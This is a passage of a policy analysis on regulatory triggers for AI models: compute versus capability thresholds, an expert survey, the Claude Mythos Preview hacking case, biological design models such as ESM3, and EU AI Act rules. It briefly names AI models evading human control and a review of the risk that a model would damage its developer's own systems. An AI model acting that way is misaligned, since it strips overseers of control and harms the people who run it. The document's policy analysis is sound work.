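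Filtering may have worked so much better here than at Moonshot because O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training and tested for knowledge, which is concentrated in recognisable documents. Writing exploits depends more on skills that ordinary programming also teaches. The biological result is limited because the models were small and could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. If a model can search the web, its general ability to understand what it finds may matter more than what it remembers.

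### What experts said about thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts what each kind of threshold should do. The survey was a project of Oxford researchers, the Centre for the Governance of AI and OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy arm. Of the 379 people invited, 268 belonged to OECD.AI's expert network and 111 were other AI researchers. In September and October 2024, 166 of them rated their agreement with some or all of 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

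| Statement | Mean |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds should indicate when a system needs extra safeguards | 1.21 |
| The limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
| Compute alone should not decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk | 1.20 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| Different capabilities should have different thresholds | 1.06 |
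| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be based on training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single training compute threshold | −0.53 |

On average, the experts favoured capability thresholds for choosing safeguards and gave more limited support to compute as a first filter. They also agreed that different types of threshold should serve different purposes and use different measures (1.13). They disagreed most over the statement that some thresholds should be based on training compute (standard deviation 0.97).

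Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using compute to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79). They were also less worried about the limits of evaluations (0.67, against 1.46 for the others). They may know the tests better, but their employers also have an interest in rules that rely on tests the companies run themselves. Only about 25 respondents came from the private sector, so their averages are imprecise.

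The survey measured what a group of specialists preferred in 2024, not how often each kind of trigger is wrong. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that asking about thresholds may have suggested to respondents that thresholds are desirable. In a parallel public consultation, 26 of 45 participants said that compute thresholds should be combined with other kinds.

### A general trigger for audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information check the safety and security practices of leading AI companies. Their trigger is general but does not use compute. It covers developers of general-purpose systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. The proposal focuses on closed models, partly because auditors face different access problems when anyone can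 download a model.

Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. The most capable systems most need an audit because they are new and therefore the least well understood. Capabilities are also more directly related to risk than the computation or money used to produce them. Regulators favoured compute early on, but they focused on counting the compute used in pre-training just as reinforcement learning and computation at inference were becoming more important.

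Brundage and colleagues accept that cruder measures, such as compute, revenue and spending, are easier to administer and explain, and that companies can better predict whether a rule based on them will apply. If progress stalled, a time-based threshold would cover very few systems, at least until other developers caught up, because last year's best score would be almost as high as this year's. Brundage and colleagues therefore want any legal version of the threshold to be easy to change.

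Their trigger also misses systems that have a dangerous specialised ability but poor general scores. To catch these, they suggest several thresholds, one based on general capability and others on specific risks, and crossing any one would be enough. In the illustration of 1,000 models, at a correlation of 0.83, a general trigger at the top 10% misses 40 dangerous hackers. Adding a perfect hacking test would catch those 40, so the combined rule would cover 140 models and miss none. Lowering the general threshold to the top 30% instead would cover 300 models and still miss seven. However, somebody would have to run the hacking test on the 900 models below the general threshold. Real tests are also imperfect, and each additional danger would require another test.

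False alarms need a different remedy. Brundage and colleagues mention letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant exemptions quickly, so that harmless systems avoid burdensome audits. Such exemptions would make a low general threshold easier to tolerate. Kimi K3's rapid improvement at hacking suggests that an exemption should apply to a particular version of a model and lapse when the developer trains it further.

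## The argument from hazards nobody has listed

A domain-specific trigger covers only dangers that someone has already named. If a new model were dangerous in some other way, a regulator who relied on a list would have no test for the danger and no particular reason to look for it. Supporters of general triggers build an argument on this gap:

1. New models gain abilities that their makers did not predict.
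2. A list of dangerous capabilities covers only the hazards that somebody foresaw.
3. Some unforeseen hazards would be severe or irreversible.
4. Some scrutiny should therefore follow from general capability alone.

The conclusion also needs an unstated assumption, that more capable models are more likely to have unforeseen hazards. Without it, a regulator might as well examine models at random. The assumption is plausible because a model that can do more things has more ways to cause harm, but a less capable model could still be the first to show a new danger. The argument also does not favour any one measure of general capability, so it supports a benchmark index as much as a compute threshold.

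### Where the argument comes from

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the argument in detail. Its 24 contributors came from AI companies, universities and research institutes, and included Sara Hooker, who criticised compute thresholds a year later. Contributors did not necessarily agree with every claim. The paper proposes rules for highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. It deliberately says "could" because many of the proposed precautions have to start before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. It gives four examples of such abilities: helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, spreading personalised disinformation, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. It presents these as a few salient possibilities, not a complete list.

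Anderljung and colleagues called the first premise the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add compute and data, but researchers had seen specific skills improve abruptly, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. A general model might be good at so many tasks that nobody could test them all. Users also kept finding abilities after release. For example, models solved more problems when users told them to reason step by step.

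The paper offers several possible triggers without settling on one. The simplest would cover any broadly trained model above 10^26 FLOP, since more compute makes dangerous capabilities more likely. The paper leaves out narrow models, such as one built to search for toxic compounds, because their makers intend the harm or can at least foresee it, and more targeted rules can deal with them.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed "until it is too late to avoid severe harm". Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in October 2024, partly because they "may miss emerging risks", according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

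*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* makes the strongest version of this argument. It contrasts AI with aviation, where engineers have historical data and know how aircraft fail, and concludes that dangerous-capability evaluations "fail to address unknown failure modes". That is true of a test for one named danger, because a quiz about viruses doesn't measure a model's ability to manipulate financial markets. It is too strong a claim about testing in general, because testers can also explore a model without a fixed list of dangers.

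A compute threshold doesn't identify an unknown failure either. It doesn't need to under the paper's proposal, which is to halt training above the threshold. But most general triggers let the model go ahead after some scrutiny, so someone still has to find the hazard.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Critics soon disputed the evidence for abrupt improvement, which they called a "mirage" produced by the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps, and an answer counts as correct only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, completes the task with probability p^10.

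| Accuracy on each step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A researcher who recorded only completed tasks would see almost no progress for a long time and then a leap, even though the accuracy of each step was improving steadily. Recording that accuracy might have allowed the researcher to forecast the leap.

Anderljung and colleagues gave two replies. The first is that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter. People want to know how often a self-driving car crashes, for example. The second is that although some smoother measure may predict the leap, researchers often don't know in advance which one. When a model gets an arithmetic problem wrong, one researcher might call the answer nearly right if the number is close. Another might do so if the model made only one mistake, such as multiplying instead of dividing. The two measures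 could give different forecasts.

Later findings support both sides. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that several supposedly sudden abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which they could predict from weaker models. In October 2024 Anthropic also said that improvements happen fairly smoothly with scale, though it thought precise predictions might become necessary later.

The simulated network attack used by the UK's AI Security Institute illustrates the dispute. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 11, 16 and 22 of its 32 steps, which is a fairly even rise. The two Opus models never completed the whole attack, in 15 and 10 attempts respectively, but the early Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts and a later, stronger version in 6 of 10. The critics could point to the average number of steps as the smooth measure.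 But what matters to the victim is whether the whole attack succeeds, and a regulator could not have predicted from an average of 16 steps how soon a model would manage that.

Even a smooth trend can be hard to forecast. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The first rate implies 2.8-fold growth over a year, and the second implies 5.9-fold growth. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster rate, and it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

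The first premise requires only that developers often can't predict how good the next model will be at a particular task, not that abilities appear from nowhere. The evidence supports this weaker claim. However, underestimating a skill already on the list is a different mistake from leaving a skill off it.

### How much a list leaves out

The second premise is almost true by definition, but the size of the gap depends on how broad the entries are. An entry for cyberattacks also covers methods of attack that nobody has thought of yet. The four examples from 2023 still include most of the dangers that leading developers test for. They leave out the automation of AI research, for which Anthropic added a threshold in October 2024, but researchers had already discussed self-improving machines for decades. The record is mildly reassuring, although three years is a short time and testers are less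 likely to find dangers they aren't looking for.

Broad entries have a cost. "Evading human control" covers a great many possible failures, but it gives testers little idea of where to start.

The third premise is the hardest to test, because nobody can estimate the size of a hazard that nobody has described. Whether harm is reversible depends partly on who has the model, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. Anderljung and colleagues mention LLaMA, a model that Meta shared only with approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted its parameters on several public websites. If someone had then discovered a dangerous ability in the model, Meta could have done little about it.

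### Precaution and its price

With so little direct evidence about unlisted hazards, the case for acting on them is a precautionary one. In the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, the precautionary principle applies where damage could be serious or irreversible. In such cases, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A measure still has to be cost-effective, and a simple inequality shows what that involves. Scrutiny of a model is worth its cost if

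p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the model has a severe hazard nobody has listed, d is the chance that scrutiny finds it in time to prevent the harm, L is the loss, and c is the cost of the scrutiny.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an unlisted hazard has probability p of causing a $10 billion loss. A $5 million programme of open-ended testing and monitoring with a 10% chance of finding the hazard in time would be worthwhile if p were above 0.5%. A one-year ban that cost $1 billion and was certain to prevent the harm would be worthwhile only if p were above 10%. An official who put p at around 1% could defend the programme but not the ban.

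Nobody knows the value of p, and it probably differs from model to model. Precaution therefore supports temporary measures that impose little burden much more readily than drastic ones. Any harm from delay must count as part of that burden. A model that finds flaws in software can help the people who repair them, so keeping it from everyone harms security as well as costing money.

Anderljung and colleagues also suggest avoiding large jumps between models as a precaution. A standard could limit each training run to some multiple of the compute used for the largest model already known to be safe, with an adjustment for better algorithms. If the multiple were three, for example, and a model trained with 10^26 operations had proved safe, the next could use up to 3 × 10^26. The limit would reduce how many new hazards could appear at once, though it would not reveal what they were. It would also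 slow developers whose models turned out to be harmless.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model from general release, largely because of its hacking ability. The company's safety policy had stopped mentioning that danger six weeks earlier. The details make this a complicated example of a hazard missing from a list.

Anthropic's policy had never set a threshold with required safeguards for hacking. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set such thresholds for only two groups of capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the automation of AI research. It listed "Cyber Operations" in a separate table of capabilities that needed more investigation, and defined it as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. One example was finding new chains of zero-day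 exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't know about.

Anthropic said that the right threshold was unclear and that stronger safeguards might be unnecessary because defenders could use the same skills. It promised to consult experts, test models before or after release, and consider giving access in tiers or phases.

Version 3.0 dropped the entry. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic gave no reason in the new policy. They suggest the company may have come to think cyberattacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe, the only kind of harm the policy addresses. None of the four updates up to July 2026 restored the entry.

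| Date | Policy | Model |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Version 2.2 lists cyber operations for ongoing assessment, without a threshold | |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 omits cyber operations | Anthropic's staff get a first early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April 2026 | Version 3.1, in force since 2 April, also omits them | Anthropic announces the model and limits it to selected partners |
| 8 July 2026 | Version 3.4 still omits them | |

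According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model, the first sign of trouble was that early training results pointed to very strong general capabilities. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a new model widely. The review addressed the risk that the model would damage the company's own systems, rather than the risk that customers would use it for crime.

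Later tests showed the leap in hacking. In one, the model had to exploit known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs programs on web pages, with some of the browser's defences removed. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded reliably. Mythos Preview also found and exploited zero-day flaws in major operating systems and browsers with little human guidance.

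Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. Rathod (2026), a blogger, quotes the company's explanation that the skills were "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most concerned that the model could turn flaws into working exploits and combine them into a complete attack. The company therefore offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing, a defensive programme. The safety policy did not require this decision, according to a footnote in the system card.

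### How big was the leap?

Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that the early alarm looked exaggerated. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished developing an exploit for a known flaw from finding unknown flaws.

The leap in exploit development was real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some comparisons had found the two models equal because they used an early version of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

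Epoch AI was less certain about how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so the increase may have come from more searching as well as a better model. In curl, a heavily audited software library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in judging which ones were real and serious.

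Commentators disagreed about whether this was a break with the past. The blogger Zvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model was roughly on trend, given its greater size and the time since earlier models, but had still reached a frightening level. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Fox similarly describes a "threshold effect". Both views are compatible with Epoch AI's finding, because steady progress in several underlying skills can suddenly change what an attacker can complete.

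The case is poor evidence for hazards that nobody can foresee. Anderljung and colleagues named cyberattacks in 2023, and the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says the institute has tracked cyber skills since that year. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that models already had sophisticated cyber skills throughout 2025. Anthropic's 2025 definition nearly described what Mythos Preview would do. The hazard was missing from the list in April 2026 because Anthropic had removed it.

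The case is better evidence for the assumption that general capability is linked to danger. A dangerous skill grew out of general improvements, without special training, and the general signs appeared first. Those signs justified a closer look, but identifying the hazard required hacking tests, which Anthropic already had because people had long worried about hacking. A domain-specific cyber trigger would also have worked if the policy had contained one. Because it didn't, the outcome depended on the company's discretion, and a less cautious company with the same policy could have released the model without breaking its own rules.

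### Objections to scrutiny without a list

Critics can reasonably ask what an official should do with a general trigger, since it doesn't specify what to test for. In the inequality above, d could be close to zero, and then even scrutiny that takes little effort would be wasted. A partial reply is that some precautions work without a named hazard. A developer can protect any model against theft, release it first to a small group, watch how people use it and keep the ability to withdraw it. Anderljung and colleagues also recommend repeating a light risk assessment about every three months after release, because users and new tools may bring out further abilities. Choosing safeguards against a particular danger still requires domain-specific triggers.

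A more serious worry is that the scrutiny might never end. No test can prove that a model has no unlisted hazards, so a suspicious regulator could always demand another one. Legislators can respond by limiting the duties in advance. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that when an assessment finds no severe risk but leaves considerable doubt, the developer should monitor the model closely and keep its parameters from high-risk parties. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the model could be reclassified as safe. That is reasonable if many people have used the model and developers have had to report incidents, but a year in which hardly anyone used it would be weak evidence of safety.

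The 2023 paper also proposes clear exemptions for models that have no reasonable chance of being dangerous, such as those trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Another option in the paper would cover only models more capable than any already shown to be safe, so the threshold would rise as regulators cleared stronger models. But a weaker model trained on different data might have a dangerous skill that the stronger one lacks, so a regulator would have to judge which differences matter.

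Lists can also grow. Anderljung and colleagues warn of "regulatory creep" if officials keep adding capabilities, and suggest that legislators specify what officials should consider, such as the likely scale and probability of the harm. They concede that such estimates would be difficult and contentious.

The last objection is that cheaper methods could do the same work. Developers could search for new risks without a fixed list, as the EU's Code of Practice already asks some of them to do. They could report incidents, and regulators could update their lists regularly. Each method is useful, but each has limits:

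- An open-ended search depends on the searchers' imagination, and a company has little incentive to find a reason for delaying its own product.
- Incident reports can reveal dangers that nobody imagined, but only after something has gone wrong. They suit hazards that begin with small losses, such as a new kind of fraud, better than hazards whose first incident could be a disaster.
- List updates work if the warning comes early enough. A regulator who had used the earlier trend to decide when to add a cyber threshold would have expected Mythos Preview's skill at exploits about seven months too late.

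These methods also don't remove the need for a general trigger. Somebody has to decide which developers must search for unlisted risks and report incidents, and a list of known dangers is a poor basis for that decision. A general-capability threshold, set high enough to spare small developers, is a more natural one. The general trigger should therefore require these methods instead of a long and undefined investigation of every model above the threshold.

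## Biological models below the general thresholds

A biological design model learns patterns in proteins, DNA or similar molecules, then predicts how a molecule will behave or proposes a new one. Many of these models have the same basic design as a chatbot. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, so a developer can train a model on proteins in much the same way as on sentences. Users of ESM3, a protein model from the American company EvolutionaryScale, enter what they know about a protein, such as part of its sequence or shape, and the model fills in the rest.

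Researchers use biological models to design medicines and vaccines, but somebody might also use them to design a pathogen or toxin. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, argues that chatbots may help more people succeed at a biological attack, whereas specialised models could make the worst attacks worse. In Anterola and colleagues’ formula for expected harm, a chatbot would mainly raise the number of attempts and their chance of success, while a biological model could raise the harm from each success.

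General compute thresholds miss most biological models because they are small. In a 2026 survey of 1,196 AI models used in biology, Epoch AI found that most had between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. The largest biology-specific training runs used about a hundredth as much compute as those of the leading general models.

### The American threshold of 10^23

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, addressed this problem with a hybrid trigger. Developers had to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the threshold was only 10^23 for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". The order used the type of data as a sign of danger and the operation count to select the largest models of that type. The reports had to cover cybersecurity, red-teaming and other work on managing risk.

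The clause gives no reason for choosing 10^23. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how people could misuse biological design tools, which supports having a separate threshold but doesn't explain this number. Perhaps the drafters set both thresholds near the largest training runs of the time. In April 2024 Heim knew of no model above 10^26 and only one that appeared to exceed the biological threshold. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* counted more than a dozen within a factor of ten of the biological threshold. If so, 10^23 reflected the compute used to train the largest biological models, not a finding that such models become dangerous at that level.

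The model above the threshold was xTrimoPGLM-100B, which has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion protein tokens. The usual formula, six times parameters times tokens, gives 6 × 10^23 operations. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap Research developed the model, so an order addressed to American companies would probably not have covered them. In 2024, the largest version of ESM3 exceeded the threshold about tenfold. EvolutionaryScale believed this was the most compute ever used to train a biological model.

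The word "primarily" left a gap for models trained on a lot of biological data but even more text. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations. Its training data included protein and gene databases but was mostly text, so the lower threshold probably didn't apply. A larger model could have trained on far more biological data without reaching either trigger. A training run of 10^25 operations typically uses about ten trillion tokens. Public databases hold roughly seven billion distinct protein sequences, which would come to two trillion tokens at ESM3's average of about 280 per protein. If a developer included them all, they would make up a fifth of the training data and account for 2 × 10^24 operations, 20 times the biological threshold. A regulator could close this gap by counting the operations used on biological data, whatever their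 share of the training.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued, and by April 2026 the federal government had not replaced the biological trigger with an equivalent. It is unclear how many more models the threshold would have covered. Epoch AI initially estimated that the compute used for biological sequence models was growing eight- to tenfold a year. Using a larger dataset, Villalobos and Atanasov found that it grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and that growth then slowed notably.

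### Is ESM3 a general-purpose model?

The EU AI Act has no separate threshold for biological models. Its presumption of systemic risk starts at 10^25 training operations, and the largest ESM3 model took 1.07 × 10^24 to train, according to the preprint *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024). Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the European Commission should designate ESM3 as a systemic-risk model by decision. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so ESM3 must first qualify as one.

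The Act requires such a model to display "significant generality" and to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative test, under which a model normally qualifies if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The number matches the American one, but the Commission uses it as a sign of breadth. It chose the number as the typical compute for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data.

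The answer also depends on which version of ESM3 is meant. Qureshi and colleagues focus on the smallest version, because anyone can download it, and attribute the 1.07 × 10^24 operations to it. But *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the preprint, gives parameter and token counts that show the figure belongs to the largest version.

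| Version of ESM3 | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1.4 billion | 300 billion | 2.5 × 10^21 | Anyone, by downloading it |
| Medium | 7 billion | 560 billion | 2.4 × 10^22 | Through an API |
| Large | 98 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | Through an API |

The open version used about a fortieth of the compute that the Commission's test requires, so it would not meet the test even if protein sequences counted as language. Only the large version, on which Hopkins bases her argument, exceeds 10^23. This weakens the case for designation, because the open version is the hardest to control and falls furthest below every threshold.

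Supporters of coverage can still point to the EU AI Act. A recital says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general, and even the open version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion. ESM3 can predict a protein's structure, describe its function and design new proteins, and other software can build on the results. An annex to the Act mentions "biological sequences" among the inputs and outputs that the Commission may consider when it designates a model. Hopkins adds that the guidelines refer to "language" without specifying human language. The guidelines also allow for exceptional models that fail the indicative test but are still general.

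The best counter-argument comes from an example in the European Commission's guidelines. The Commission says that a model trained with 10^24 operations, almost exactly the compute of the large ESM3, is not general-purpose if it was trained specifically to model weather patterns or physical systems and can do only a narrow set of tasks. A weather model might forecast rain, wind and temperature, and many other programs could use its forecasts, but all of these tasks belong to one field. If several tasks within one field were enough to make a model general-purpose, the category would include many large scientific models that have nothing to do with weapons.

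The comparison between proteins and language is also too broad, since it would apply equally to chess games, which can be written in notation. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it found that no other kind of output gives such a wide range of abilities. ESM3 accepts keywords about a protein's function, but it can't discuss a contract or write a program. The annex's mention of biological sequences doesn't settle whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model, because the annex lists criteria for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk, and the mention could refer to a chatbot that also reads DNA.

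The counter-argument is stronger on the current texts, although the guidelines are not binding and the Court of Justice has the final say. Qureshi and colleagues themselves conclude that the Act does not appear to regulate ESM3 in any meaningful way. However, a model can be too specialised for the Act and still be dangerous. Their evidence of danger is a judgement, based on the model's documentation and not tested, that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps in a biological attack easier. Before releasing the open version, EvolutionaryScale itself organised a review by outside scientists, who unanimously found that the benefits greatly outweighed the risks.

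Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies:

- The Commission could interpret "generality" broadly and designate ESM3.
- It could revise its guidelines to cover models that perform many tasks within one specialised field.
- Legislators could amend the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to be designated.
- The EU could use other laws, such as export controls or its proposed Biotech Act.

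They call designation the easiest short-term remedy, but would prefer to combine it with new guidelines. An amendment would take longer but would fit the problem better, since the concern about ESM3 is its specialised skill rather than its breadth. New guidelines would have to name biology explicitly to avoid covering weather models too. The guidelines would also leave out many academic models. Hopkins notes that the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and Epoch AI's survey found that universities produce most of the publicly documented biological models.

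### How risk relates to compute

As with language models, more compute improves performance within one family. Hayes and colleagues tested how accurately three sizes of ESM3 predicted protein structures, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores were 0.78, 0.85 and 0.88, and each increase took at least 35 times as much compute. The relationship is weaker across families. On a related test, a small ESM3 matched an older protein model that had used 27 times as much compute. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to training ESM3 on structure and function as well as sequences. ESMFold, which is built on that older model, scored 0.86 for structure, above the medium ESM3.

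These tests measure ordinary scientific usefulness. Epoch AI suggests that compute may matter even less for misuse. It found that data availability and quality seemed to limit progress in biological AI more than compute did. Training compute estimates were available for only a small subset of the 1,196 models, so outsiders couldn't have applied a compute threshold to most of them.

Before training the open ESM3, EvolutionaryScale took the precaution of removing 10.6 million sequences related to viruses or to organisms and toxins on a US government control list. It then compared the filtered model with one trained on unfiltered data using the same amount of compute.

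| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations, viral proteins (correlation) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations, other proteins (correlation) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Structure of viral proteins (accuracy) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The filtered model did no better on mutations in viral proteins than a simple baseline with no knowledge of the protein family, but it did almost as well as the unfiltered model on other proteins. A compute threshold would treat the two models identically, as it would the filtered and unfiltered versions of the language models studied by O'Brien and colleagues. But the filter had only a small effect on how well the model predicted the structure of viral proteins, so a developer who removes data still has to test what the model can do.

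### Triggers based on data and function

Several current proposals therefore start with the data. In April 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) suggested that the US Congress create a process for deciding whether to restrict especially sensitive biological datasets to approved users, an arrangement called managed access. It also recommended common standards for evaluating biological models, and it proposed that federal oversight of research that could be used for harm be extended to private companies and to work done entirely on computers. The government has some leverage over data because, as CSET points out, it owns, helps fund or contributes to many of the databases.

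A data trigger can apply before training, since developers know what data they are about to use. It can also be narrow. A trigger based on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, would have covered 38 of the 1,009 models in Epoch AI's survey with information on training datasets, or less than 4%. A rule covering any viral sequence would cover many more models, because UniProtKB, a standard protein database, includes viral sequences (about 2% of its entries). Legislators would need to specify which sequences count, and perhaps how many.

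Even a narrow rule would produce false alarms, because vaccine developers also need data on dangerous viruses. The duties it imposes should therefore be light at first, such as registration, secure storage and a test of the finished model. Misses are harder to prevent. About a fifth of the models in the survey were fine-tuned versions of existing ones, and Epoch AI warns that people who can download a model may restore a missing ability by training it on the excluded data. A trigger that covered only the original training run would miss this, so it should apply again whenever someone trains the model further on sensitive data.

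Testing what a model can do would measure its danger more directly. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Candace S.Y. (2026) proposes capability thresholds linked to proportionate responsibilities for everyone involved in biological AI, and argues that risk also depends on users' expertise and intent, their access to laboratories and the safeguards in place. A capability threshold could separate a vaccine model with no worrying abilities from one that needs restricted access, even if both were trained on data from the same viruses.

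Too few developers run such tests for a regulator to know where to set the threshold. Only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's survey had reported evaluations related to risk, and most of those were leading language models. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, says that basic measurements of what biological models can do are still missing. The ESM3 comparison shows that filtering reduced one ability, but nobody has established what score would make a model dangerous. Until someone does, data is the more practical trigger for deciding which models need safeguards, though tests of function can show whether a safeguard has worked.

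## How the EU AI Act combines the two kinds of trigger

The EU AI Act uses general-capability triggers to decide which models it covers. It then addresses specific dangers, mostly through the voluntary Code of Practice.

| Step | Condition | Kind of trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI (GPAI) model | Normally more than 10^23 operations, with language, image or video output | General | Documentation and copyright duties |
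| GPAI model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | General | Notification, risk assessment, security, incident reports |
| Quick tests | Points that the developer chooses, such as an increase in compute | Mostly general | Light evaluations during development and use |
| Risk tiers | A measured level of a dangerous capability | Domain-specific | Safeguards against that danger, or no release |

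Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 illustrate the steps. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B but did better in the four-benchmark comparison.

### Entering the rules

Article 3(63) defines a GPAI model by its generality, which a developer can't easily measure, so the Commission's guidelines add the training-compute test of 10^23 FLOP that arose in the debate over ESM3. Ten A100 chips running at their rated speed could do that much training in about a year. According to *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, the Commission preferred a single number, which developers could estimate, to a list of tasks. A model above the threshold is still not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, enlarge images or play games.

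Llama and DeepSeek-V3 can write about almost anything, so both are GPAI models. Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced GPAI models, and Recital 111 repeats this definition. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This presumption applies to Llama but not to DeepSeek-V3.

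For this threshold, the guidelines count all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. That includes computation used to generate synthetic data that the developer later discarded, but not publicly available synthetic data or failed experiments. The Future of Life Institute adds that estimates must be accurate to within 30%, so a model as close to the threshold as Qwen2.5-72B could be on either side of it.

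The Act requires a model's provider, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market, to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold. If the provider learns earlier that the model will cross it, the two weeks start then.

### Contesting the presumption and designating smaller models

A provider can use its notification to rebut the presumption. Under the guidelines, it can cite benchmark results and scaling laws (observed relationships between a model's size or compute and its performance) as evidence. Meta would have a good case for Llama, which was far behind the leading models by late 2026. But the duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the evidence, so a provider can't delay them with a weak rebuttal.

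The Commission can also designate a GPAI model below 10^25. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities, taking account of seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
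- the computation used for training, or related measures such as cost, time and energy
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, with the presumption at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Most of these criteria are general measures, and none refers to help with weapons or cyberattacks. The European Commission notes in its guidance on AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, so it is hard to predict whether DeepSeek-V3's good benchmark results would outweigh its low compute. The benchmark index and reach measure proposed for the Joint Research Centre would quantify some of the criteria.

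Designation is harder to predict for a general-purpose model that matches the most advanced models at hacking but is ordinary at everything else. Article 51 does not specify whether matching them in one ability is enough or whether the model's capabilities as a whole must match. If one ability is enough, designation can serve as a domain-specific entry trigger, at least for general-purpose models; otherwise the Act has no such trigger.

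A designated provider can ask for reassessment after six months, and again six months after a refusal. Article 52 requires each request to contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation.

### Duties, and the one-third rule for modified models

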